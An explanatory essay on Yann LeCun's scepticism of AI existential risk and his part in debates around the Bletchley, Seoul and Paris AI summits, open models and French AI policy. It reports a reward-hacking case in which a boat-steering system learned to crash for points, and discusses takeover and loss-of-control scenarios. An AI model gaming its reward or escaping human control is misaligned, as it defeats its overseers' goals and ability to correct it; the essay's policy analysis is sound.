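# Yann LeCun on the international AI summits from Bletchley Park to Paris

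## What are the AI summits, and what did LeCun think about AI risk before they began?

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments discuss artificial intelligence with AI companies, researchers and civil society groups. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1–2 November 2023. About 150 people attended, including ministers, company leaders and academics, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. France hosted the third in Paris on 10–11 February 2025, with a programme that gave more room to innovation and public benefit.

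The declarations that came out of these meetings are statements of political intent. They do not legally bind the governments that signed them, and no court or inspectorate enforces them. In the Bletchley declaration, the governments "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", and they leave each country free to regulate according to its own circumstances. Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, found few firm commitments in it and thought this natural in a first attempt that rivals such as the United States and China both had to accept.

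Twenty-eight countries, including those two, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. It focuses on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and some narrower systems that could do comparable harm. The signatories worried that people might misuse such models on purpose and that the models might not do what their makers intend. They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not use the words "extinction" or "existential". They also listed bias, privacy and fairness among the problems to address, and recommended a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

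The summit's firmer results were outside the Declaration. Countries and companies agreed that governments should help to test new models before release. The British government also commissioned a report on the state of the science from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who was by then one of the best-known voices on AI risk. Bengio is an old friend of LeCun, who became one of the summit's most prominent critics.

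### LeCun before Bletchley

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial neural networks on data and underlies most of today's AI. He joined Bell Labs in 1988 and there developed convolutional networks, which later became the dominant technique for image recognition. He became a professor at New York University in 2003 and joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 to build its AI research laboratory, as he told the US Senate in the *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023). He became Meta's chief AI scientist in 2018 and held that post during all three summits. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

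By the spring of 2023 the three laureates disagreed in public about where their work was leading. Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers and, as Mogg reports in *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown*, thought it "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. Bengio thought current systems were nowhere near that dangerous but saw too much uncertainty about the next few years. He also signed an open letter that the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months.

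LeCun argued against the letter on 7 April 2023 in an online conversation with Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023) drew thousands of viewers, according to VentureBeat's *Titans of AI industry Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun oppose call*. LeCun said the proposal looked like "a new wave of obscurantism" (*Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*). He compared it with the Ottoman Empire's ban on the printing press, after which, he said, a region that had led in mathematics and science became an intellectual backwater. Ng's objections were more practical. Summarizing the event in *AI startups face compute shortage* (2023), he wrote that a pause could work only if governments imposed it, which would damage competition, and that six months would make little difference in a process lasting decades.

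LeCun said there was "no question" that machines would outdo people in every domain at some point in the next few decades. But he argued that nobody yet had a design for such a machine, so it was premature to discuss how to make it safe, just as an engineer cannot design seat belts for a car that does not exist.

### Research regulation and product regulation

The conversation with Ng also contains LeCun's clearest early statement of the distinction between regulating research and regulating products, which underlies much of his later criticism. He opposes limits on what people may develop, such as the six-month pause, which would have forbidden laboratories to train a model whatever they meant to do with it. He accepts conditions on what companies may release to the public. His examples were drugs, cars and aeroplanes. An agency checks that an airliner is safe before passengers board it,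 but no agency forbids the study of aerodynamics. He also thinks limits on research would be self-defeating, because they would hold back the knowledge that makes technology safer.

When a member of the audience asked what would justify a pause, LeCun answered that a company should try a product on a small scale and not deploy it if real harm appeared. Early cars had poor brakes and no seat belts, and people corrected these faults as they found them. Under this approach, some people may be harmed before the faults are fixed. LeCun made the same comparison with aviation in an interview with TIME later in 2023, and the magazine's editors added a note to TIME's *Yann LeCun* that the trial and error behind today's air safety had killed thousands of passengers. Trial and correction does not work at all for someone who fears that the first serious failure of a very capable AI might leave no chance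 to correct it. LeCun partly conceded this to TIME, saying that weighing benefits against harms is not a trade-off for people who believe the risk is existential, but he thought that belief "a big jump to make".

The distinction between products and research is also hard to apply to large AI models. In the talk with Ng, LeCun classed GPT-4 as a product because OpenAI had turned from open research to commercial work and no longer revealed how it made its models. By that classification, a pause on training GPT-4's successors would have stopped product development at least as much as research. LeCun was less categorical about stopping product development, which he called "a question". The ideas raised at Bletchley fall on both sides of the distinction. Testing a model before release resembles certifying an aeroplane, but according to the UK government's summary, some participants wanted governments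 to test models early in their training, which is much closer to supervising research.

LeCun did not object in principle to governments acting together. In his Senate testimony on 19 September 2023, six weeks before Bletchley, he spoke of an "urgent need" for governments, especially democracies, to set common AI standards, and he praised the voluntary commitments the White House had agreed with AI companies. He was speaking for Meta as well as for himself, so the testimony is weaker evidence of his personal opinion than the conversation with Ng. Still, it suggests that his later attacks on the summit did not come from hostility to international meetings about AI in general.

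### Why he did not fear a takeover

In 2023, much of the worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, depended on the idea of a "hard take-off", in which an AI system improves so quickly, perhaps within hours or days, that people have no time to notice the danger and respond. LeCun argued about it on Twitter that spring with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who thinks that superintelligent AI would very probably kill everyone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the exchange in *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* (2023), where a reader's comment quotes LeCun as calling the hard take-off "utterly impossible". Another comment attributes to him the view that, at worst, engineers would find no way to make such systems safe and so would not deploy them.

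Mowshowitz was scathing, especially about LeCun's suggestion that laws might keep superintelligent machines in check as they do corporations. The East India Company, one of the first great corporations, raised armies and conquered territory. The reader who quoted the "utterly impossible" line was milder, and also found the fastest scenarios far-fetched, but put the chance of a take-off lasting months at more than 10 per cent. This reader thought the real disagreement was about how much warning people would get and how reliably a company like Meta would stop if it could not make its system safe. That seems right, because LeCun's confidence depends on people getting enough warning and companies reliably stopping, and in these exchanges he mostly took both for granted.

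He gave the fullest public statement of his view on 13 June 2023, at a Meta press event in Paris. That week, 42 per cent of the 119 chief executives who answered a survey at a Yale meeting thought that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). LeCun told the journalists that the fear of an AI takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines". He argued that an advanced system would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that its makers would not build it if they realised it was unsafe. In a BBC report that 21st Century Chronicle reprinted, he said the idea that scientists would turn on a superintelligence and see it take over the world "within minutes" was "just preposterously ridiculous". He expected AI to advance gradually, starting with something about as capable as a rat.

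The remark about human nature is a short version of an argument LeCun made in 2019, in a *Scientific American* article with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that intelligence is separate from the wish to dominate, which humans have because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies. LeCun told TIME that orangutans, which are clever and largely solitary, have no such wish. He argues that because machines did not evolve, they will have only the objectives their designers give them, and that designers can hard-wire limits the machines cannot break, much as legislators write laws for people.

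Those who fear loss of control mostly accept that machines will not inherit human ambition, but they argue that a system can do damage while pursuing a badly specified goal. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who testified beside LeCun at the Senate hearing in September 2023, gave an example, recorded in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2024). Programmers had trained a system to steer a boat around a course, but they specified the reward wrongly, and the system learned that the quickest way to collect points was to crash the boat. The example counts against LeCun's assurance that engineers clever enough to build a superintelligence would also be clever enough to give it good objectives, though it does not show that such a system would escape control.

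LeCun was also calm because he had a low opinion of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to predict the next word of a text. He granted that they were unreliable and hard to control, but he thought them a detour on the way to human-level AI and believed that Hinton's alarm came from overrating them. In Paris he predicted that developers would almost completely abandon language models within a few years, as Kahn (2023) reports in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*. More than three years later, the leading AI systems are still built on them. LeCun's opinion of extinction fears has not changed. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), published after he left Meta, he calls them wrong, and "extremely destructive" because some teenagers take them seriously and become depressed.

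### Open models and Meta's interest in them

Open models are AI models whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a model acquires in training. Anyone who has them can run and adapt the model on their own machines without asking the developer. LeCun usually says "open source", although strictly that term also requires open code, details of the training data and a free licence. He told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the weights matter most because the code is simple and not very innovative, while the weights are so expensive to produce that only large companies can afford it.

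Meta entered this field with LLaMA, a language model it released in early 2023 to vetted researchers for non-commercial use. The weights soon leaked online, and many other people began to use them. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta asking whether it had acted irresponsibly. As Kahn describes it, the fear was that the model would help people run scams, spread misinformation or carry out cyberattacks. Answering questions at the hearing that September, LeCun stressed that the first LLaMA "was not made open source" and did not mention the leak. He described the precautions for its successor, Llama 2, which Meta had released openly in July: a filtered training set, thousands of hours in which a separate team tried to provoke dangerous output, a trial with outside hackers, and rewards for people who reported weaknesses.

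LeCun argued that open models are safer because more people can test them and fix their faults. He also told the senators that if people come to get everything they read through AI assistants, no single company should own those assistants, since one company could not represent all the world's languages and cultures. He wanted openness not to be "regulated out of existence", but he did not want governments to require it. Ding was unconvinced about opening the most powerful models. He preferred OpenAI's arrangement, in which customers use a model through the company's servers and the company can set rules for its use.

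LeCun's employer, Meta, had a lot at stake in this dispute. It had no major chatbot of its own in mid-2023, and investors were complaining that it lagged behind. By giving its models away, it could hope that other firms would build on them and make them what LeCun called in his testimony an "industry standard". OpenAI and Microsoft supported new agencies that could license the training of very large models. LeCun thought that the companies behind such proposals wanted to quash competition from open models and smaller firms. The same reasoning applies to Meta, which stood to lose from any rule that made open release harder. He admitted to TIME that working there "colors my opinion, to some extent". His article with Zador suggests that this influence had limits, at least on the question of a takeover, because he wrote it before Llama existed, although he was already at the company.

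In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes a general scepticism at Bletchley towards open models, because no one can withdraw them once a dangerous capability is discovered. To him it seemed aimed almost entirely at Meta's Llama 2. The objection also points to a weakness in LeCun's own position, because the off switch he described in Paris works only for a model that runs in its maker's data centre. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, a company that discovers a fault can correct the next version but cannot recall the last. LeCun argued in 2023 that developers had been releasing open language models for about three years and the predicted harms had not appeared. That was a fair point about the models of the time, and by Frank's account the delegates at Bletchley did not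 regard current systems as an existential risk either, but they disagreed with LeCun about future models.

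## What did LeCun object to in the Bletchley Park summit?

LeCun raised two objections in an interview with the Financial Times in October 2023, in the weeks before the summit. He said it was far too early to debate existential risk, and that the rules some AI companies wanted in the name of safety would give those companies control of the industry. He also confirmed that he would attend.

### Was it too early to debate existential risk?

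LeCun told the newspaper that the debate would be "very premature" until researchers had a design for a system that could rival a cat's ability to learn. He said that regulating the most advanced models now would be like regulating jet airliners in 1925, before anyone had invented them. He had made the same argument about seat belts in his conversation with Ng, but here he used the cat comparison to specify when the debate could usefully begin.

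His reason, he said, was that current models did not understand how the world works and could neither plan nor really reason. A 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, but no car could teach itself to do the same. He thought OpenAI and Google DeepMind had been "consistently over-optimistic" and that human-level AI still needed several conceptual breakthroughs.

The delegates at Bletchley largely agreed with him about the models of the day. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises eight roundtables from the first day. The group on loss of control found that current systems generally failed at planning towards a goal over time and posed no existential risk. It was unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that escaped human control. But it expected later models to plan better, and thought the evidence could not rule out an existential threat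 from them.

Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, chaired the roundtable on the role of scientists. Later that month a member of the House of Lords asked her whether Britain should have warning indicators for AI catastrophes, as it has for pandemics. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), she answers that this was not yet possible because nobody had an "engineer's description" of the steps from present models to a catastrophe, though she could have described in detail how one case of swine flu might become a pandemic. Given this kind of ignorance, LeCun wanted to postpone the debate, while McLean wanted to begin the research, which she expected to be done by the AI Safety Institute, the testing body Britain launched at the summit. Her conclusion seems better, since the debate will stay speculative until somebody does that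 research.

LeCun also applied his own standard unevenly. If it is too early to discuss the dangers of a machine that nobody has built, it is also too early to be confident that the machine will stay under control. Yet he told the *Financial Times* that machines smarter than people "will be under our control", and he wrote on X that he had made concrete proposals for safe AI. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* lists the six modules of his 2022 design. At its centre is a world model, which learns to predict how the world behaves. The system would use it to predict the result of each possible action, score those results against its built-in objectives and limits, and choose the action with the best score. The Decoder adds that many questions about the design remain open.

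Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, feared that talk of extinction could divert effort from everyday risks. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he recalls that governments once devoted much effort to the threat of a "Cyber 9/11", which turned out to be almost non-existent, and too little to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data on an industrial scale. His argument is about priorities, so it does not depend on LeCun's low opinion of the models.

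### How his claims about AI's limits have held up

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model completes such tasks half the time. In November 2026 it reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software, compared with about an hour in March 2025. In the same month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. He found it with the company's model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks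 every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A system probably couldn't do such work without planning or reasoning. LeCun was describing the models of 2023, and the roundtable participants agreed with him about those. But the participants were right to expect rapid improvement, and his charge that OpenAI and DeepMind were over-optimistic looks much weaker now.

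In the spring of 2026 LeCun told an audience at Brown University (2026) that AI systems "fool us into thinking they are smart" because they can manipulate language, although they are "completely helpless" in the physical world. He was talking about language, some months before Alpöge released the proof, but the argument extends to mathematics and code, which also consist of symbols. A system could master both and still be unable to predict what happens when someone pulls a tablecloth off a laid table. LeCun thinks understanding the world means being able to predict it at a useful level of detail. LeCun and Manyika (2026) give an example from fluid dynamics, where a neural network can learn to predict the lift and drag on an object without fully simulating the flow.

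This reply defends the comparison with the cat, since neither a long time horizon nor a proof shows that a machine can learn from experience as quickly as an animal or a teenage driver. But the cat now looks like a poor test of when governments should start to worry, because cyberattacks, which are carried out with code, were among the dangers that most concerned the governments at Bletchley. LeCun told the Brown audience that an AI agent which acts without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous". That is a concern about systems people already use, though it fits his long-standing view that governments may regulate products.

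### The charge of regulatory capture

LeCun told the *Financial Times* that some leading technology companies wanted regulatory capture "under the guise of AI safety". Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to protect the public end up protecting an industry's established companies. DailyAI explains that a very large company can afford to comply with regulation, while a small firm or a group of volunteers working on an open model may not be able to. LeCun also accused the leading companies of a "superiority complex" because they argued that only they could develop AI safely.

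He supported this with the history of the internet. People had made similar arguments for controlling it in its early days, he said, and it flourished only because it stayed open and decentralised. Martin draws nearly the opposite lesson, that its designers thought too little about security and everyone now suffers cyberattacks as a result. Both accounts are plausible, so the comparison does little to resolve the disagreement.

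The argument became personal on X on 29 October, three days before the summit. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, challenged LeCun to offer "arguments rather than acronyms". He thanked Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, for recognising that "snark and corporate lobbying" could not refute the case for existential risk. His list of people who had made that case included Hinton and Bengio, but also the heads of three AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

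LeCun replied the same day that these three executives were the ones doing "massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture. He wrote that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research. If their campaign succeeded, he said, a few companies would control AI, which he called a catastrophe. According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he also said that control by a handful of American and Chinese companies would threaten democracy and cultural diversity, and that this kept him awake at night.

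Hinton joined in on 31 October by responding to Ng, who had told an Australian newspaper that large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open source. Hinton called this a conspiracy theory and said, as evidence against it, that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. LeCun replied that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models. Hinton also mocked the idea that openness brings safety, suggesting that people should "open source nuclear weapons too". On 1 November, as the summit opened, LeCun repeated that he accepted rules for products but opposed limits on research. He particularly objected to "arbitrary limits on computation levels", which would restrict how much computing power a developer may use.

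Hassabis had answered on 31 October in an interview with CNBC, which appears in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. He said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture. He worried about present harms such as misinformation and bias, about misuse by bad actors, and in the longer term about whether people could control very capable systems. He wanted governments to start working on the problem of control early, not "on the eve" of something dangerous.

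Hinton's answer works better against Ng than against LeCun, who had not accused him of acting for a company. A sincere scientist can still be useful to a lobbyist. Hassabis's denial carries less weight, because a company trying to shape the rules in its favour would also deny it. CNBC noted that DeepMind was closely advising the British government before the summit, though this does not prove bad faith. McLean told the Lords committee that opinion on catastrophic risk did not divide along commercial and academic lines. Hassabis has also kept to his position. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes his proposal for an American body that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. A slowdown would restrain his own company as well as its rivals, though a large firm might still find the screening easier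 to bear.

LeCun's argument is therefore more convincing about the effects of regulation than about people's motives. Expensive rules can favour big companies whatever their executives believe. But he kept attacking motives. On 31 October he wrote that at least one big technology company, meaning his employer, Meta, was releasing open models and "not lying about AI existential risk". In 2026 he accused Anthropic of lobbying to make open source illegal, according to the French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He was more than a spokesman for Meta's policy, since by his own account he had argued hard for the open release of Llama 2 in weekly debates among the company's leaders before Mark Zuckerberg agreed to it.

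### The Mozilla statement

On 31 October, LeCun signed a milder version of the argument, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Ng also signed, as did Jean-Noël Barrot, then France's digital minister, and several people from the French AI company Mistral. Wodecki (2023) reported about 150 signatories in *5 Takeaways from the UK's AI Safety Summit*, and the number has since passed 1,800.

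The signatories conceded that people could abuse open models or deploy them badly, but argued that the same was true of closed models and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power. They also wanted to help regulators monitor large AI systems, and were more welcoming of oversight than LeCun was on X that week. The statement does not mention human extinction, and its signatories acknowledged disagreeing about how developers should manage and release open models. LeCun's signature is good evidence that he supported openness, but not that the other signatories shared his view of existential risk.

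### LeCun and open models at the summit

DW's *AI* (2023) names LeCun among the prominent people at Bletchley. Martin writes that Meta promoted an optimistic view of AI there "in force", with LeCun making the scientific case and Nick Clegg, the company's president of global affairs, making the political one. Fortune (2023) reported on the first morning that Clegg had already called the fears about AI a "moral panic". There is no public record of what LeCun said in the closed sessions. The published summaries name each roundtable's chair but do not attribute remarks to anyone.

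LeCun would have welcomed some of the conclusions. McLean's roundtable found that "current models are not the answer" and called for research on new designs with safety built in from the start. He had been arguing for something close to this for years. The roundtable also warned against the concentration of power that had come with the internet. There is no evidence that he attended it.

The summaries are cautious about open models. The roundtable on unpredictable advances credited them with transparency and with helping research, but it had "particular concern" about misuse and raised the objection Frank described, that release is irreversible. It asked for an open discussion of the risks and benefits. Another group observed that open models can spread quickly between countries. McLean's group wanted people to discuss the matter "but not too heatedly", which suggests that the discussion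 had been heated.

None of the summaries recommends banning open source. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advised the British government, told Politico in an article that OpenUK (2023) reprinted that there was "no real consensus" at the roundtables she attended. She compared the case for open source to saying that anyone can have a gun, but added that banning open source would give all the power to the big companies. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, was more favourable to open source. He had seen small start-ups become billion-dollar companies within months by building on it, and he thought there was "a very high bar" to restricting it in any way.

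### Was he fair to the summit?

Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, answered the complaint about distant dangers by saying that the meeting was about next year's models. The government's plans support his account. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute's first task was to prepare to test powerful models it expected companies to release in 2024. LeCun's objection applies better to the roundtable on loss of control, which suggested that governments might consider greater restrictions on frontier AI development, or even a pause in some parts of it. He opposed that kind of limit on research.

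The agreements reached at Bletchley gave less support to his fear of capture. The institute "is not a regulator" and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The agreement on testing was voluntary. Sunak thought binding requirements would probably come later but wanted to move quickly without laws for now, as Bracknell News reported. Infosecurity Magazine lists Meta and Mistral among the companies that agreed to give more access to their future models before release, alongside the three companies whose heads LeCun had accused. Clegg publicly welcomed the institute. LeCun himself had expected powerful systems to be tested first, saying in June that people were "not stupid enough" to give enormous power to systems they had not thoroughly tested, as Fortune reported.

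Other critics also saw too much company influence at Bletchley, but they wanted stronger rules. One was Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, who had signed the same Mozilla statement as LeCun. Hall said that leaving companies to regulate themselves would be like "asking the tobacco industry to stop smoking". These critics see a voluntary agreement as itself a sign of influence, because companies can abandon it when it becomes inconvenient. Their criticism fits the summit's results better than LeCun's does, since Bletchley produced no binding rule that could have kept a small competitor out.

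LeCun had more reason to worry about what might follow the summit. McLean wanted staff to move in both directions between regulators and the companies they regulate, because regulators lacked expertise. When the committee's chair pointed out the danger of regulatory capture, McLean did not deny it but thought regulators needed the skills enough to justify managing the risk. She also described an exercise in which senior civil servants considered how AI might develop by 2030. She thought the most challenging scenario was probably the one in which open models win and the government faces an "anthill" of providers instead of four or five companies that it can "squash when they are bad". A regulator who finds a few large companies easier to control may come to prefer an industry dominated by them, even if no company has lobbied for it.

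## What part has LeCun played in French AI policy?

LeCun has worked in the United States since 1988, and before 2023 much of his influence in France came through his employer. In 2015 Facebook opened a Paris branch of the research laboratory he directed. Researchers there did much of the work on LLaMA. Two of them, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, left in 2023 to found Mistral with Arthur Mensch from Google DeepMind. Mistral soon became France's best-known developer of language models.

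Meta's Paris laboratory put LeCun in an awkward position until he left the company. It let French researchers do leading work without leaving Paris, but an American company owned what they built, and the French government wanted the country to depend less on such companies.

### The French AI Commission

France has had a national AI strategy since 2018, when Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, wrote the first version. By 2023, chatbots and image generators had made it look out of date. The government asked the French AI Commission to adapt it, according to a speaker at a March 2024 parliamentary hearing recorded by the Assemblée nationale.

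The government gave the Artificial Intelligence Commission its task on 19 September 2023, the same day LeCun testified to the Senate in Washington for Meta. The co-chairs were Philippe Aghion, an economist who studies innovation and growth, and Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive. The other 13 members included LeCun, Mensch, the former digital minister Cédric O, a trade unionist and several academics. *Our AI* (2024), the official English summary of the Commission's report, explains that the government chose the members for their expertise and "in a personal capacity", so LeCun was not officially there to represent Meta.

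The members delivered their report on 13 March 2024, after 23 plenary sessions and about 600 hearings with experts and interested parties. Most of its 25 recommendations concern the economy. The members wanted the state to spend €5 billion a year for five years, about 0.3 per cent of total public spending, on training, research, computing power and the use of AI in public services. They also proposed a €10 billion public-private fund to build up French AI companies.

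All the members gave the report their "general approval", but the recommendations represent a "majority consensus", so LeCun could have disagreed with any one of them. The summary does not attribute any passage to an individual member. Readers can therefore compare the report with his views but cannot tell which parts he wrote or argued for.

### How the report compares with LeCun's views

On existential risk, the members wrote that "today's AI systems will not lead to the end of humanity", contrary to the "horror scenarios" that some people put forward. The tone resembles LeCun's, but the claim covers only current systems, as the similar finding at Bletchley did, whereas LeCun is also confident about future ones. The members worried more about cyberattacks, disinformation, stereotyped output and leaks of confidential information. They also saw a "systemic risk" that a few countries, companies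 or individuals would come to control the technology, a fear very close to the one that LeCun said kept him awake at night.

The summary's reassurance is also hard to reconcile with the forecast in its closing pages that models will gradually learn to reason, get their facts right and understand the physical world in the "months and years to come". LeCun had called the debate about existential risk premature mainly because models lacked such abilities, so if those abilities were on their way, the debate could not be put off for long. The members did recommend continuous work on anticipating how AI would develop, but the summary presents this as a way to prepare society for change and does not mention loss of control. LeCun could have accepted the forecast without changing his mind about language models, since the members did not specify what kind of model would gain these abilities.

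The report is closest to LeCun's views on open models. The Artificial Intelligence Commission recommended supporting an "open ecosystem" of developers because it would bring transparency, pluralism and competition. The members thought openness could make AI systems more secure and help people develop defences against malicious uses, which is roughly what LeCun had told the Senate. They wanted open developers to have legal certainty and good data, and the state to become better at inspecting and evaluating models. The summary does not discuss the objection raised at Bletchley that release is irreversible.

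But their reasons were partly national. They noted that one American company held 80 per cent of the world market in the design of graphics processors, the chips AI developers rely on. Three American companies took 80 per cent of the growth in French spending on cloud services. The members regretted that a handful of companies had mastered AI and that none was European. LeCun also objected to control by a few companies, but Meta was itself a very large American company and stood to gain if French firms built on its models. A French start-up that adapts Llama need not rent a model from OpenAI, but it still depends on an American company for the next version.

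The proposals on international governance are more surprising from a body that included one of Bletchley's leading critics. The members wanted a coalition of like-minded countries to found a World AI Organization, which governments, companies and civil society would run together. It would share scientific findings about AI and set binding standards for AI systems and their audits. On this point the French report asked for considerably more than Bletchley's voluntary agreements.

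LeCun could have supported this proposal without contradicting himself, since he had called for common standards in his Senate testimony. The summary does not specify whether the standards would cover only finished systems or also how developers train them, and that determines whether the proposal is consistent with his distinction between products and research. The proposal also gives companies a share in running the body that would write the rules, an obvious opportunity for the regulatory capture he had warned about.

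The members made two further international proposals. One was a fund of €500 million a year for AI in the public interest, including free and open AI services and independent research. The other was a "1% AI" scheme, in which international companies that invest in computing power would offer 1 per cent of it to developing countries. Bouverot, one of the report's two leading figures, went on to organise the Paris summit as President Macron's special envoy. LeCun had no comparable role in it.

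The members recommended an "AI exception" for public research that would free researchers from administrative constraints, raise their pay and make it easier for them to work part-time for companies. LeCun had long combined a university post with his job at Meta. The recommendation resembles his wish to leave researchers alone, but it deals with paperwork rather than safety limits.

### The counter-report

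The Commission's critics answered with a counter-report, *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France"), whose title parodies that of the official report, "AI: our ambition for France". They complained that members from Meta, Mistral and Google had conflicts of interest and that nobody on the Commission specialised in AI safety.

The first complaint applies most strongly to Mistral. A €10 billion fund for French AI companies and a tax credit for firms that rent computing power in France would help a young French developer of language models, and Mistral's chief executive was helping to write the recommendations. Meta had less to gain from the money, but it had a clear interest in legal certainty for open models.

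Parts of the report were also uncomfortable for Meta, LeCun's employer at the time and the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The Artificial Intelligence Commission wrote that social networks "are undermining political systems" and complained that the existing approach to data had favoured the "digital giants" with hundreds of millions of users. It also wanted to enforce the European rule that developers of large models must be open about their training data. Meta would have been unlikely to choose these passages if it had captured the Commission, but they do not show that LeCun was impartial, because a majority could have adopted them against his wishes.

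People appointed in a personal capacity speak only for themselves, but they still have interests, as LeCun's admission to TIME about his own job suggests. The Commission's better defence is that its members argued freely with one another and heard hundreds of outsiders. Some conflict of interest is also hard to avoid because companies employ so many of the leading AI researchers. Excluding all of these researchers would deprive a government of much of the available expertise, but the government could balance them with people who disagree with them and have no stake in the industry.

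The second complaint is therefore the more serious one. The summary sorts the expertise of members and staff under five headings, none of which is safety: sovereignty and competitiveness; training, research and technologies; ethics, society and creation; public service; and international experience. Several members understood very well how AI models work, but that is different from studying how they fail or how people might lose control of them. The summary dismisses the fear of extinction in a single sentence without an argument, and a safety specialist would probably have asked for one.

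### The letter to President Biden

The critics supported their case with a letter to President Biden that LeCun and Mensch had both signed in November 2023, while they were members of the Commission. Biden had just issued an executive order on AI, and the signatories feared it would hold back open models. They told him that recent progress had resolved the "black box" problem.

A neural network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that no engineer chose individually. Developers can inspect every one and still be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer. They therefore have to judge its safety by how it behaves in tests, and it may behave differently in situations that nobody tested. By 2023 researchers had made some progress in identifying what parts of a network do, but they were far from explaining a large model as a whole, so the statement in the letter was wrong.

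It was also a convenient mistake for people arguing against restrictions on open models. Publishing a model's weights has the advantage of letting outsiders study the model, but it does not reveal what the weights mean. If the black box problem had been solved, anyone who downloaded a model could check what it would do, and the argument that openness brings safety would be much stronger.

Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the programmer John Carmack both conceded the error. The counter-report's critics found no retraction by LeCun. A signature on a joint letter is weaker evidence of what someone believes than their own statement, and LeCun had said repeatedly that year that language models were unreliable and hard to control. He may well have signed without weighing that sentence. Even so, he let a false technical claim about safety go to a head of state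 under his name while he was advising a government on AI. This lends some support to the critics' wish for a safety specialist on the Commission.

### From Meta to AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), where he is executive chairman. At the RAISE Summit, a technology conference in Paris in July 2026, he said he had left to build world models and considered large language models a dead end, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

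The French state quickly took an interest in the company. According to Boursorama's *IA* (2026), the economy ministry announced on 15 June 2026 that AMI Labs had joined the Next40, a state-backed list of 40 start-ups that the ministry presents as the most innovative in France. The listing is a mark of official favour rather than a subsidy. Still, LeCun now has a company whose success the French government publicly encourages, which was never quite true of his laboratory at Meta.

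In November 2026, LeCun and 58 others, from all 27 member states, signed an open letter asking the European Union for a dedicated AI budget within its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution’, 59 tech leaders warn*, reports that the other signatories included Aghion, by then a Nobel laureate, and the heads of the AI companies ElevenLabs, Lovable and DeepL. Negotiations on the long-term budget had already begun, and the signatories warned that anything left out of it would not exist before 2035.

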